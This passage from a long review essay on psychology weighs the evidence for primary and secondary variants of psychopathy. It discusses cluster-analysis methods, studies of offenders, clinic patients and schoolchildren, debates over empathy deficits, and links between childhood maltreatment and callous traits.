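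In the bottom two rows, which cover people who aren't callous, the anxious half reports just as much extra trauma, so the difference has nothing to do with callousness. If trauma had made some anxious people callous, the first group should report more of it than equally anxious people who aren't callous (the third group). To check this, researchers need to measure all three groups and match the first and third closely on anxiety.

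Defenders of two routes can best reply by accepting all of this and looking for differences that anxiety can't explain, especially in the causes of callousness. Frick, Lilienfeld and colleagues (1999) cite research that found different correlates in antisocial people with and without high anxiety, and think some of these may reflect distinct causes. Twin studies can test this more directly by estimating how far genes account for callousness in each group.

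Defenders can also argue that psychopathy has separate routes without dividing it into types, since separate causes can produce a smooth spread of scores. Guay and colleagues accept that this may be true of psychopathy. A taxon (a distinct category) would have pointed researchers towards a specific cause. Guay and colleagues think that, without a taxon, researchers may have to follow people over many years to find the causes.

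Two routes are therefore possible without a gap in the scores, but the evidence that they exist still has to come from somewhere else.

### How cluster analysis works

Psychologists often look for evidence of distinct types with model-based cluster analysis or the closely related latent profile analysis. Both assume that the scores come from a mixture of groups, each with its own average and bell-shaped spread. The researcher doesn't specify in advance who belongs to which group or how many groups there are.

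For example, *Comparing Psychopathy Subgroups Based on Restricted and Unrestricted Offender Samples* (Graupman, Miller and Kosson, 2025) analysed scores on the four PCL-R facets for 574 men in an American county jail, all with total scores of 27 or more. The software fitted models with one, two, three and then four groups, each time searching for the averages, spreads and group sizes that would make the men's scores most probable.

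Adding a group practically always improves the fit, just as a tailor with more measurements can cut a closer suit. Researchers therefore use an index that charges for complexity. The most common is the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), for which lower is better:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here n is the number of people, k is the number of quantities estimated, and L measures how probable the actual scores are under the model. A third group added nine quantities to estimate: four averages, four spreads and one group size. These raised the BIC by 57.2 points, but the better fit lowered it by 59.3. The three-group model's BIC was therefore about 2 points better, at 6,436.6 against 6,438.7 for two groups.

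By the paper's calculation, three groups are about three times as probable as two. A significance test also favoured three, but two other indices, which penalise extra groups more heavily, favoured two.

The model gives each man a probability of belonging to each of three groups, and the researchers put him in the most probable one. The men placed in one of these groups had an average probability of only 0.65 of belonging there, while researchers usually want at least 0.75. Even if the model is right, about a third of the men in that group probably belong in another.

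Unlike splitting people at the average, the method can find a single group. In the invented population above, a good analysis with enough people should do so, because anxiety among the callous tenth still follows a single bell curve. But real questionnaire scores are often lopsided, with many people near one end. Two overlapping bell curves can fit a lopsided distribution better than one, so the software may report two groups where there is only a continuum.

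Cluster analysis also can't show how people developed the traits that place them in a group. If researchers include anxiety among the scores they cluster, the resulting groups will usually differ in whatever accompanies anxiety, as the two halves of the callous tenth did in the invented example.

### More than two types

Even Karpman used more than two types. He divided primary psychopaths into aggressive-predatory ones, who go after what they want by force, and passive-parasitic ones, who live off others and turn aggressive only when they have to.

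In *Variants of Psychopathy in Adult Male Offenders*, Mokros, Hare and colleagues (2015) found something similar in 1,451 offenders with PCL-R totals of 27 or more. Three groups, which they called manipulative, aggressive and sociopathic, fitted the facet scores better than one. They again found clearly separable groups in another 497 offenders. They regard the manipulative and aggressive groups as versions of traditional psychopathy. The sociopathic men were antisocial but lacked the others' emotional detachment and had more negative feelings.

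The sociopathic group is not the same as the secondary variant, though the two are easy to confuse. Ben wouldn't fit into the sociopathic group because he scored 15 out of 16 on Factor 1, so emotional detachment is one of his most obvious traits.

Graupman and colleagues also found three groups among their 574 high scorers, which they call manipulative, explosive and antisocial-lifestyle. When they analysed all 1,438 men in their study, including those with low scores, they found four. They review earlier work by Hervé, by Olver and colleagues, and by McCallum and colleagues, who used the same four facet scores and didn't agree on the number either:

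| Study | High scorers only | Full range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hervé (2003) | Four groups (27 or more) | – |
| Olver and colleagues (2015) | Two groups (25 or more) | – |
| Mokros and colleagues (2015) | Three groups (27 or more) | – |
| McCallum and colleagues (2022), people with a history of sexual violence | Two groups (25 or more) | Four groups |
| Graupman and colleagues (2025) | Three groups (27 or more) | Four groups |

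Studies using other measures have produced different results. Boduszek, Debowska and Willmott (2017), in *Latent profile analysis of psychopathic traits*, gave a questionnaire to 1,126 male prisoners and found five groups. The "high psychopathy" group contained only 7.1% of the men.

The choice of cut-off affects which groups appear. When Mokros and colleagues raised theirs from 27 to 30, the sociopathic group disappeared. In Graupman and colleagues' study, the "prototypical psychopathy" group consisted of 293 men who had high scores on everything. When the low scorers were removed, the new analysis put 127 of these men in the explosive group, 114 in the antisocial-lifestyle group and 52 in the manipulative group.

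A cut-off can also produce contrasting profiles by simple arithmetic. Suppose a man scores zero on the two items outside the factors. To reach the cut-off of 27, he needs only 11 of the 20 points on Factor 2 if he has the maximum of 16 on Factor 1, but 19 if he has 8 on Factor 1. A sample of men who have just passed the cut-off will therefore include smooth manipulators whose lives are moderately chaotic and men with very chaotic lives who are moderately charming, because men who are moderate on both factors score below 27.

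Defenders of the two-route view can reply that most of these studies weren't designed to find a secondary group. Graupman and colleagues point out that researchers who cluster only psychopathy scores have often failed to find one, while those who add anxiety or other signs of distress have commonly succeeded. The existence of manipulative and aggressive versions of primary psychopathy doesn't conflict with two routes either, because people who became callous in the same way could still differ in intelligence, physical strength or temper, and so in how they exploit others.

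This is a fair answer to the complaint about numbers, but if an anxious group appears mainly when researchers include anxiety in the analysis, finding one does little to explain why its members are callous. The explosive group also makes the two schemes hard to fit together. These men had the highest average PCL-R total, 35.4, and Graupman and colleagues classify them as a type of primary psychopath. Yet their average trait anxiety score was 72.9, almost the same as the antisocial-lifestyle group's 73.0 and higher than the manipulative group's 65.2. The difference between the explosive and manipulative groups wasn't statistically significant, but if it is real, many explosive men would count as secondary under a definition based on anxiety.

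### Whether psychopaths lack empathy

The arguments so far assume that Adam and Ben are both callous and try to explain how they became so. Larsen, who teaches philosophy and forensic science at the University of Toronto Mississauga, questions that assumption. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), he argues that hundreds of well-designed studies fail to support any of the most common claims about psychopathy. He reached a similar conclusion in an earlier review of decades of Canadian research, described in the University of Toronto's *Outdated understanding of psychopathy impairs treatment, contributes to stigma*.

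Cooperman (2026), in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, quotes Larsen's claim that people diagnosed with psychopathy perform just like ordinary volunteers in empathy experiments. Larsen also disputes the idea that their emotions are shallow. He says clinicians may think that a prisoner feels very little, but measurements of the prisoner's sweating, heart rate and brain activity suggest otherwise. He also disputes the idea that psychopaths can't control their impulses.

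Larsen has practical reasons for making this argument. He describes his book as criminal justice activism as well as scientific criticism, and The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?* (2025) reports that he doubts whether courts and prisons should use the diagnosis at all. A judge who believes a man is incapable of empathy may well treat him differently from a judge who believes he is capable of it but didn't show any.

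If Larsen is right, the primary route is harder to defend than the secondary one, because only the primary route is supposed to begin with a weak response to other people's distress.

Many researchers disagree with Larsen about the evidence. Guay and colleagues list experiments in which psychopathic people responded abnormally to others' sadness or fear, had trouble with fearful expressions, and were slow to learn from unpleasant experiences. Given these results, it is hard to believe that there are no differences at all. But the list dates from 2007, and Guay and colleagues compiled it to justify looking for a taxon, so it doesn't show how many similar experiments found no difference.

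The physiological evidence is mixed too. Hofmann and colleagues report that Lykken found in the 1950s that psychopathic people sweated less when they expected something unpleasant. Several later studies found normal heart-rate responses. In one, by Hare and colleagues, psychopathic prisoners waiting for something unpleasant sweated little, but their heart rates rose sharply. Hare took this as a sign that they were coping well and suppressing their fear. Taken separately, the two measures would lead to opposite conclusions about how much the prisoners felt.

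Another reply is that "empathy" covers several abilities. Cognitive empathy means working out what someone feels, and emotional empathy means being moved by it. According to *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density*, people high in primary psychopathy often have normal or even better cognitive empathy, while both variants lack emotional empathy. Adam could therefore do well on a test of naming the feeling in a photograph. This reply doesn't apply to experiments that measure emotional responses directly. If both variants lack emotional empathy, that also counts against the phenocopy claim, because Ben is supposed to have kept those responses.

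Cooperman wonders whether the tests are too simple, and how many real psychopaths would volunteer for them and answer candidly. Larsen's critics could accept her conclusion that the people we call evil may know exactly what their victims feel and still not care. Both prisoners broke their neighbours' wrists, whatever they score in a laboratory. Larsen's evidence therefore challenges the usual explanation of callous behaviour much more than the existence of that behaviour.

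However, clinicians have trouble judging the inner part of callousness. In Graupman and colleagues' jail study, pairs of trained raters independently scored some of the same men. Their agreement on the emotional facet was 0.63 among all the men but only 0.45 among the high scorers, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some drop is inevitable when everyone in a sample has similar scores, but researchers divide these high scorers into variants, and the raters often disagreed about how callous they were.

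The two-route view also suggests its own explanation for Larsen's normal results. Suppose ordinary people average 50 on a test of responses to distress, calm psychopaths average 40 and anxious psychopaths average 60. In a study with equal numbers of both variants, psychopaths would average 50 and their responses would look normal. A careful researcher could still notice that their scores were more spread out than other people's, and could separate the two groups by anxiety. If Larsen is right, each group should average about 50.

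## Cluster studies of prisoners, detained youths and patients

Psychologists have looked for calm and anxious groups of high scorers among prisoners, patients, detained teenagers and ordinary schoolchildren. Most have used model-based cluster analysis or latent profile analysis.

The scores that the software uses to form the groups are the clustering variables. Anything else that the researchers compare afterwards is an outside measure. If trait anxiety is a clustering variable, a difference in anxiety between the groups is not a discovery, because the software used anxiety to form them. The same goes for a difference on an outside measure that closely resembles a clustering variable.

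### Prisoners with high scores

Hicks, Markon and colleagues (2004), in *Identifying Psychopathy Subtypes on the Basis of Personality Structure*, gave a personality questionnaire to 96 male prisoners with PCL-R totals of 30 or more. Its scales measure traits such as how easily a person gets upset (Stress Reaction), how ready he is to hurt or frighten people (Aggression), and how far he plans ahead (Control). The researchers compared 54 statistical models, which differed in the assumed number, size and shape of groups among the prisoners. A model with two groups fitted best.

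They called 30 of the men emotionally stable psychopaths. These men seldom got upset and enjoyed being in charge. The other 66, the aggressive psychopaths, felt mistreated, acted on impulse, kept their distance from others and were quick to attack. In *Personality Constellations in Incarcerated Men Who Scored High on Psychopathy*, Blagov (2009) points out that the stable men's answers weren't very different from those of 125 prisoners who weren't psychopathic. He thinks the stable men might seem normal in some situations, much as Cleckley's phrase "mask of sanity" suggests.

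The aggressive men also reported more fights, an earlier first arrest, more drinking problems and more anxiety, and they did worse on a vocabulary test. The differences in fights and anxiety add little, because Aggression and Stress Reaction scores were used to form the clusters. The other differences are more informative, since the questionnaire didn't measure them directly. But nearly all of this information came from the men themselves, which Blagov considers the study's main limitation.

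The two groups may also have little to do with psychopathy. Claes, Tavernier and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Personality Subtypes Based on the Five-Factor Model Dimensions in Male Prisoners*, sorted 110 Flemish prisoners by five broad personality traits, without first selecting men for psychopathy. They too found an emotionally stable group and an aggressive one with poor self-control. If ordinary prisoners divide in the same way, Hicks and his colleagues may have found how prisoners differ from each other, which doesn't necessarily explain how any of them became callous.

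Jennifer Skeem and colleagues (2007) used anxiety more directly, clustering men by their PCL-R scores and their scores on a trait anxiety scale. They began with 367 men serving at least four years in Sweden for violent, non-sexual crimes, and kept the 123 who scored 29 or more on the PCL-R. Two groups fitted best, a primary group of 74 men and a secondary group of 49. *Using the Psychopathic Personality Inventory to identify subtypes of antisocial personality disorder* (Cox, Edens and colleagues, 2013) reports an 87% probability that the model had put a man in the right group. On that estimate, about 16 of the 123 men were in the wrong group, which is a good result for this kind of research.

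The secondary men were more irritable and withdrawn, and less assertive. They had more features of borderline personality disorder (unstable moods, relationships and self-image) and were more likely to have a major mental illness. Some of these differences may only reflect the difference in anxiety, because the same self-report questionnaire measured anxiety, irritability, withdrawal and assertiveness. The finding about mental illness is stronger because it came from a checklist that assessors fill in to judge a person's risk of violence.

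The secondary men were neither more impulsive nor less narcissistic than the primary men, although some theories predict these differences. They had lower psychopathy scores. According to Blagov, they were about equally antisocial but less arrogant and deceitful. This fits poorly with the two-route view, which is meant to explain why two people are equally callous.

### Jail inmates with a wide range of scores

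Some researchers have kept low scorers in the analysis. Jennifer Vassileva, David Kosson and colleagues (2005) studied 200 jail inmates, combining PCL-R scores with measures of anxiety and of drug and alcohol problems. They also used the Interpersonal Measure of Psychopathy, on which a rater records how often a man shows each of 21 behaviours typical of psychopathy during his interview.

They found four groups. Two had little or only moderate psychopathy, and the other two looked like the primary and secondary variants. The primary group averaged 13.3 out of 16 on Factor 1 of the PCL-R, while the secondary group averaged 10.4. Their Factor 2 averages were much closer, at 13.2 and 13.8. The secondary men were about as unstable and antisocial as the primary men, but less cold and manipulative. Ben, with 15 points on Factor 1, would have been unusual in the secondary group.

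Swogger and Kosson (2007) tried to repeat the result with 258 European American men from a county jail, using a different sorting method. They also found four groups, including a primary and a secondary one. The primary men again had the highest interpersonal and emotional scores, followed by the secondary men. The secondary men were more anxious and had severe drug problems.

On outside measures, both groups had committed a wider variety of crimes than the non-psychopathic inmates and had more symptoms of antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based largely on persistent law-breaking and irresponsibility. The primary group had more charges for violent crimes than the other groups.

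A new sample and a new sorting method gave similar results, which is encouraging. But Kosson worked on both studies and the clustering variables were similar, so the second study was less independent than it could have been. The result for violence also seems to conflict with the 2004 study, in which the aggressive men reported more fights. The two studies measured violence differently, though, and a man can get into many fights without anyone calling the police.

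### Testing the same men with a different questionnaire

Norman Poythress and colleagues (2010) recruited 1,413 men from American prisons and court-ordered drug treatment, and analysed the 691 who had antisocial personality disorder. They clustered these men by three PCL-R facets and by anxiety, avoidance of danger, three kinds of sensitivity to reward, and childhood abuse.

The men fell into four groups: a primary group, a secondary group, a large group without much psychopathy, and a group that nobody had predicted, the "fearful psychopaths", who had the interpersonal traits of psychopathy but avoided danger. The secondary group reported a lot of abuse, but that isn't a finding, because abuse had helped to define the group. Their scores on the emotional facet were only moderate, so many of them may not have been especially callous.

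Cox and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original study, then tested whether a single questionnaire could sort the men into the same groups. They used the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, a self-report measure with eight scales, which 679 of the men had completed. With a statistical method called discriminant function analysis, they looked for the combination of scales that best separated the four groups. To make the test fair, they predicted each man's group with a formula calculated from the other men's scores.

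The predictions from the questionnaire were right for 42.1% of the men. Putting every man in the largest group would have been right for 28.7%.

| Original group | Men | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 141 | 39.0% |
| Secondary | 153 | 26.8% |
| Fearful | 190 | 44.7% |
| Not psychopathic | 195 | 54.4% |

The questionnaire was least accurate for the secondary group. It correctly identified about 41 of the group's 153 members and placed about 43 in the non-psychopathic group. Coldheartedness, the scale closest to callousness, didn't improve the predictions once the analysis accounted for the other scales.

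Cox and colleagues also compared the new groups with each other. As in the original study, the men the questionnaire classed as secondary were more anxious, depressed and impulsive than those it classed as primary. But the new secondary group had fewer externalizing problems, which include aggression and drug use, than the new primary group, whereas the original secondary group had more than the original primary group. The new primary men also described themselves as more dominant than the new secondary men, a difference the original groups hadn't shown.

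The use of a questionnaire could explain the failure to recover the secondary group. Unlike a PCL-R rating, a self-report inventory depends on what a man knows about himself and is willing to admit. Graupman and colleagues note that the two kinds of measure agree only modestly about the interpersonal and emotional traits. But if self-report is too weak to recover the secondary group, we should also be cautious about studies that use it to find one, including most studies of young people.

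### Adolescents at a mental health clinic

In 2013, Kahn, Frick and colleagues extended the research to young people outside the justice system (*Distinguishing Primary and Secondary Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits Among Adolescents*). They studied 272 patients aged 11 to 18 at a community mental health service in the American Midwest. About half were girls, 90% were African American, and nearly all came from families poor enough to qualify for public health insurance. Only 18% had a diagnosis of conduct disorder.

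The researchers clustered the young people on four variables: CU traits, anxiety and depression, exposure to stressful or traumatic events, and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. For each CU item, they used the higher of the parent's and the young person's ratings. The other three scores came only from the young people.

The software selected a three-group solution. The primary group (85 people) averaged 7.7 out of 12 on CU traits and the secondary group (91) averaged 8.2, which wasn't a significant difference. The remaining 96 people averaged 5.8. Kahn and colleagues call them "anxious-conduct" because they were nearly as anxious as the secondary group and also had behaviour problems.

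Unlike most others, this study therefore includes a group of anxious young people who are less callous. Interviews and records showed sexual abuse in 36% of the secondary group and 16% of the anxious-conduct group, so anxiety alone doesn't account for the difference. But trauma was one of the variables used to form the clusters, so we would expect more abused children in the secondary group.

Several of the other results depended on who answered the questions. The two problem scales below compare each person with others of the same age, and higher scores mean more problems.

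| Measure | Primary | Secondary | Anxious-conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and depression, young person's answers | 51.6 | 60.5 | 59.7 |
| Anxiety and depression, parent's answers | 60.4 | 64.5 | 62.7 |
| Externalizing problems, young person's answers | 52.7 | 64.6 | 58.8 |
| Externalizing problems, parent's answers | 69.7 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| Interviewer gave the young person the lowest credibility rating | 25% | 11% | 11% |

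The primary group reported far fewer behaviour problems than the secondary group, but the parents' answers didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Answers about impulsiveness and cruelty followed the same pattern. Kahn and colleagues conclude that young people with the primary variant tend to understate how badly they behave, either to deceive people or because their behaviour doesn't bother them.

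Another possibility is that some boys in the primary group were more anxious than they admitted. Parents rated the primary group as somewhat less anxious than the secondary group, but not significantly less anxious than the anxious-conduct group. The software did not use the parents' ratings of anxiety to form the groups. If a boy with a high enough CU score said he had no worries or nightmares and that nothing bad had happened to him, he would have gone into the primary group whether or not this was true.

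If Ben had come to this clinic at 14, five years after he stopped crying, he might well have told a stranger that he never worried and that everything was fine at home. The study would then have classified him as primary. If this happened often, the groups differ partly in how much the young people were willing to say.

Two differences appeared in both sets of answers. The secondary group was more physically aggressive and pursued rewards more eagerly. But when Kahn and colleagues applied a stricter test to allow for the many comparisons they had run, the difference in aggression held only in the young people's own answers.

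The claim that the two groups were equally callous also depends on a weak measure. The combined CU scale had an internal consistency of 0.51. Ratings by parents and young people correlated at only 0.15, so a teenager's rating of his own callousness barely predicted his parent's rating.

### Detained boys and Dutch pupils

Colins and colleagues (2018), in *Psychopathy in detained boys*, looked for the two variants in much larger samples. They used self-reports from 847 detained boys and checked the results in another 749. They clustered the boys on three dimensions of psychopathy and on anxiety, which should have made it possible to detect a secondary group.

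Colins and colleagues found four groups: a control group, one with high anxiety, one with moderate psychopathy and one with high psychopathy. The boys with high psychopathy didn't divide into a calm group and an anxious one. The second sample gave much the same result. The researchers then added depressed mood, anger, maltreatment and past arrests to the clustering variables. They found three of the four groups again, but still didn't find the expected calm and anxious groups with high psychopathy. They conclude that their findings challenge the relevance of separating primary from secondary psychopathy in young people.

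The boys in the high-psychopathy group had more conduct problems, used more alcohol and drugs, and were more aggressive than the control group. The psychopathy scores therefore reflected real differences in behaviour, but the highest-scoring boys didn't split into separate groups by anxiety.

This result is hard to dismiss because the samples were several times larger than in most studies that had found the two variants, and the researchers repeated the analysis in new boys. One possible explanation is that some boys may have been careful about what they admitted because they were locked up and answering in a clinical setting. Another is that anxiety varies smoothly among callous boys in detention, with no clear point at which to divide them.

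Zwaanswijk and colleagues used almost the same ingredients in schools and got the expected pair. Their 2,855 Dutch pupils filled in a questionnaire on three dimensions of psychopathy and another on trait anxiety. Five groups fitted best:

| Group | Pupils | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Low psychopathy, low anxiety | 1,260 | 44.2% |
| Slightly raised psychopathy, low anxiety | 889 | 31.1% |
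| High psychopathy, low anxiety | 302 | 10.6% |
| High psychopathy, high anxiety | 219 | 7.7% |
| Low psychopathy, high anxiety | 183 | 6.4% |

The secondary group and the group with anxiety but little psychopathy reported the most problem behaviour. This suggests that much of the secondary group's problem behaviour is linked to anxiety, and that pupils can have such problems without being callous. In the whole sample, scores on the emotional dimension of psychopathy, the one closest to callousness, were unrelated to trait anxiety, so we would expect some pupils to score high on both by chance.

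A high score also means something different in a school. The pupils in the two psychopathic groups scored high compared with their classmates, but few would have much in common with a man who scores 30 on the PCL-R. Together the two groups made up 18% of the pupils, far more than any estimate of how common psychopathy is.

### Studies that left anxiety out of the sorting

If the calm and anxious groups are real, cluster analysis might find them even without data on anxiety. A few studies come close to testing this.

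Arthur Alterman and colleagues (1998) studied 252 patients on methadone, a treatment for opioid addiction. They clustered the patients by their PCL-R factor scores, symptoms of antisocial behaviour in childhood and adulthood, and scores on a socialization scale. They compared the groups on anxiety, depression, hostility and guilt, which were not used in the clustering. Blagov describes three of the six groups as having higher psychopathy. Two of these, with 27 and 30 members, were anxious and depressed. The third, with 38, was low in anxiety, depression and guilt.

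The difference in anxiety was a genuine result here, so it supports the two-route view more directly than the same difference does in most of the better-known studies. But even in the three relevant groups, only 47% to 70% of the patients scored at least 20 on the PCL-R, and a score of 20 is well below any usual cut-off. Also, when an analysis produces six groups, some will probably be more anxious than others.

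Ronald Blackburn and Jeremy Coid (1999) sorted 164 violent men from English prisons and a maximum-security hospital by their symptoms of personality disorder. Three of the six groups averaged 31 or 32 on the PCL-R. One was mainly antisocial and narcissistic, one paranoid and antisocial, and one had many borderline symptoms. The borderline group had more of a history of mood and anxiety disorders than the narcissistic group, and a lower average score on Factor 1. This fits the expected pattern quite well, but borderline symptoms include intense and unstable moods, so the sorting was partly based on emotional distress.

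Studies that cluster people by PCL-R facets alone have produced conflicting results on anxiety. In a 2016 study of offenders with the full range of PCL-R scores, Craig Neumann and colleagues found that the group highest on all four facets was less anxious than the other groups. In 2025, Graupman and colleagues analysed their full sample of 1,438 jail inmates and found that the group with the highest PCL-R totals also had the highest average trait anxiety, at 72.0. The general offenders, who had the lowest psychopathy scores, averaged 58.1.

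On the two-route view, each of these high-scoring groups could be a mixture of calm and anxious men, with a higher proportion of calm men in one sample than in the other. The results would also make sense if anxiety had little to do with psychopathy and varied between samples for other reasons.

Mokros and colleagues (2020) allowed men within the same group to differ in the severity of their traits. The best-fitting model then had only two groups, general offenders and men with psychopathic or antisocial traits. The researchers found no evidence of different kinds of psychopath. Graupman and colleagues point out that nobody has yet checked this result in other samples.

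### Which findings hold up

The designs differ so much that a simple count of successes would be misleading.

| Study | Sample | Clustering variables | Result | Anxiety or trauma built in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks and colleagues | 96 male prisoners, PCL-R 30 or more | Personality scales | Stable (30), aggressive (66) | Anxiety, through Stress Reaction |
| Skeem and colleagues (2007) | 123 violent male prisoners, PCL-R 29 or more | PCL-R scores, anxiety | Primary (74), secondary (49) | Anxiety |
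| Vassileva and colleagues (2005) | 200 jail inmates | PCL-R and interpersonal scores, anxiety, substance problems | Four groups, including both variants | Anxiety |
| Swogger and Kosson (2007) | 258 jail inmates | Similar to Vassileva and colleagues | Four groups, including both variants | Anxiety |
| Poythress and colleagues (2010) | 691 men with antisocial personality disorder | Three PCL-R facets, anxiety, temperament, childhood abuse | Four main groups, including both variants | Both |
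| Kahn and colleagues | 272 clinic patients aged 11 to 18 | CU traits, anxiety, trauma, post-traumatic stress | Primary (85), secondary (91), anxious-conduct (96) | Both |
| Colins and colleagues | 847 and 749 detained boys | Three psychopathy dimensions, anxiety | Four groups, without the expected pair | Anxiety; maltreatment in some further analyses |
| Zwaanswijk and colleagues | 2,855 school pupils | Three psychopathy dimensions, anxiety | Five groups, including both variants | Anxiety |
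| Alterman and colleagues (1998) | 252 methadone patients | PCL-R factors, antisocial symptoms, socialization | Six groups, two anxious and one calm among those with higher psychopathy | Neither |
| Blackburn and Coid (1999) | 164 violent men | Personality disorder symptoms | Six groups, three with high PCL-R scores | Anxiety in part |
| Graupman and colleagues | 574 jail inmates, PCL-R 27 or more | Four PCL-R facets | Manipulative (222), antisocial-lifestyle (212), explosive (140) | Neither |

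The eight studies at the top of the table all used anxiety as a clustering variable, and seven of them found the two variants or something like them. The exception had more participants than any of the others apart from the Dutch school study. It is well established that many people with high psychopathy scores are anxious and many aren't, but much less certain that they form two separate groups.

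At least among adults, the contrast between calm and distressed people also appears when raters describe prisoners' personalities, rather than prisoners describing themselves in questionnaires. Blagov had raters describe 91 prisoners with PCL-R totals of 30 or more, using interview material and a broad set of statements about personality. He then grouped the men whose descriptions were most alike. One type was domineering and narcissistic, and another was hostile and emotionally unstable. There was weaker evidence for a thrill-seeking type. Christopher Patrick, who helped to write the 2004 prison study, had supplied the interviews, so this wasn't a fully independent check.

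There is weaker support for the two-route view's assumption that primary and secondary groups are equally callous. In the Swedish prisons and in both jail studies by Kosson and colleagues, the secondary men scored lower than the primary men on the traits closest to callousness, or on psychopathy as a whole. Poythress and colleagues' secondary men had only moderate scores, and Blackburn and Coid's borderline group scored lower on Factor 1 than the other two high-scoring groups. Kahn and colleagues found equal CU traits, but they used a scale on which parents and children barely agreed. Some anxious men are certainly as callous as Ben. But unless researchers first match the two groups on callousness, an average difference between "primary" and "secondary" men may partly reflect a difference in callousness.

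Evidence that secondary psychopaths are more impulsive than primary ones is mixed. Skeem and colleagues found no difference. Poythress and colleagues found a difference so small that a randomly chosen man from the secondary group would be more impulsive than one from the primary group about 56% of the time. Among Kahn and colleagues' young patients, the difference appeared only when the patients rated themselves.

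The studies also differ on which variant is more violent, depending on whether they measure violence by self-reported fights, recorded charges or parents' ratings.

Among the Dutch pupils, girls made up a larger share of the secondary group than of the primary group, and Zwaanswijk and colleagues cite several earlier studies with similar results. Kahn and colleagues found no sex difference in their clinic sample. This could be because girls who go to a clinic are a selected group, or because the sample was too small to show a modest difference.

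The relative size of the two groups also varies widely. In Kahn and colleagues' clinic, 52% of callous young people had the secondary variant, compared with 26% of those in an earlier study of incarcerated adolescents. Kahn and colleagues think poverty and trauma may make the variant more common among their patients. That could be true, but it can't easily explain why the two studies of high-scoring prisoners differed, with about 69% of the American men in the aggressive group and about 40% of the Swedish men in the secondary group. Both studies used almost the same PCL-R cut-off to select men, but one sorted them by a broad personality questionnaire and the other by psychopathy and anxiety. Differences between the prisoners may explain some of the gap, but many of them were probably placed in one group rather than the other because of the test used.

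## Whether genes and trauma separate the two groups

The phenocopy claim implies that Adam's callousness is mainly inherited and Ben's is mainly acquired. If so, anxious callous people should have suffered more maltreatment than calm ones, and their callousness should be less heritable.

### Maltreatment and callousness in general

Callous children have, on average, suffered somewhat more maltreatment than other children. Todorov, Devine and De Brito (2023), in *Association between childhood maltreatment and callous-unemotional traits in youth*, combined 29 studies of 9,894 young people. They found a correlation of 0.19 between maltreatment and callous-unemotional traits, or 0.23 after correcting for unreliable questionnaires. *Child maltreatment increases the risk for callous-unemotional traits* reports a correlation of 0.18 from 37 studies with 26,010 participants. De Ruiter, Burghart and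 colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of childhood maltreatment in relation to psychopathic traits*, found a correlation of 0.23 between childhood maltreatment and psychopathy in adults.

These correlations are modest. If maltreatment and CU traits both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.19 means that about 56% of children with above-average maltreatment have above-average CU traits, compared with 44% of other children. Maltreatment is also linked to conditions other than callousness. Todorov and colleagues cite correlations of 0.17 to 0.29 with depression, 0.17 to 0.25 with anxiety disorders and 0.28 with ADHD.

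Neglect seems to be linked to CU traits about as strongly as abuse. In the 2023 meta-analysis, the correlation with CU traits was 0.23 for physical neglect, 0.21 for emotional neglect, 0.22 for emotional abuse and 0.17 for physical abuse. For sexual abuse it was only 0.07 and not statistically significant. Theories of the secondary variant mostly concern abuse, but Waller and Wagner propose that cold parenting also makes fearless children more callous. If so, maltreatment could contribute to both routes.

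The larger meta-analysis offers some evidence against the theory that maltreated children become callous by shutting down their feelings. Maltreatment correlated at 0.25 with the callousness part of CU traits but at only 0.05 with the unemotional part, where emotional numbing should be most obvious. These figures combine calm and anxious children, though, so the link could be stronger among the anxious ones.

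Todorov and colleagues couldn't compare the two variants directly because many studies had used maltreatment to define the secondary group. In the 11 studies with usable anxiety scores, they found that maltreatment and CU traits correlated more strongly in samples with higher average anxiety (p = 0.04). This fits the two-route view, but the analysis compared samples rather than individual children. Detained youths, for example, may be more anxious than schoolchildren and also differ from them in many other ways.

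The two meta-analyses conflict on which samples show the stronger link. Todorov and her colleagues found a stronger link in clinical and correctional samples, but in the larger meta-analysis the correlation was 0.24 in community samples and 0.07 in clinical ones. With such a basic comparison in doubt, a difference based on 11 studies is weak evidence.

### Comparing anxious and calm callous youths

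Cecil, McCrory and colleagues (2017) compared the variants directly in *Characterising youth with callous–unemotional traits and concurrent anxiety*. They recruited 155 people aged 16 to 24 from inner-city colleges and a charity for vulnerable young people. Teachers or charity workers rated the participants' CU traits, and participants reported their own anxiety and childhood maltreatment. The researchers then formed four groups by splitting the sample at the median on both CU traits and anxiety.

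On a maltreatment scale from 25 to 125, the anxious callous group averaged 50.1 and the calm callous group 35.9, a large difference of roughly 0.85 standard deviations. The calm callous youths reported about as much maltreatment as calm youths who weren't callous, who averaged 34.0. So far, these results match what the two-route view predicts.

But the anxious youths who weren't callous averaged 45.6 for maltreatment, which wasn't significantly different from the anxious callous group. The two groups were about equally anxious, so maltreatment seems to be associated mainly with anxiety, as in the invented population where trauma had made nobody callous. With only about 40 people in each group, however, the study would usually have missed a real difference of 4.5 points.

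Another result fits the theory of acquired callousness better. The anxious callous youths reported about 0.7 standard deviations more dissociation than equally anxious youths who weren't callous. If both groups had suffered similar maltreatment, perhaps the callous youths had coped by detaching themselves. Cecil and colleagues also suggest other reasons why only some maltreated youths were callous, including a genetic vulnerability to antisocial behaviour and experiences the study didn't measure, such as bullying.

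A larger European study found no difference in maltreatment between the variants. In *Maltreatment and parenting in youth with primary and secondary callous‐unemotional traits*, Todorov, Kohls and colleagues (2024) studied 885 young people with conduct disorder or similar problems and 946 typically developing ones, all aged 9 to 18. They used latent profile analysis of CU traits and anxiety to divide the 885 into a primary group (195), a secondary group (102), an anxious group with low CU traits (135) and a group low on both (453).

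The researchers had maltreatment scores for only 62 youths in the primary group and 42 in the secondary group. Both groups reported more abuse and neglect than typically developing youths, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. Across all five groups, group membership accounted for 4% to 16% of the variation in scores, depending on the type of maltreatment.

Both studies used the Childhood Trauma Questionnaire, so their averages can be set side by side. Each scale runs from 5 to 25.

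| Sample and group | Emotional abuse | Physical abuse | Emotional neglect | Physical neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleges and charity: callous, calm | 8.1 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| Colleges and charity: callous, anxious | 12.5 | 10.5 | 12.0 | 8.8 |
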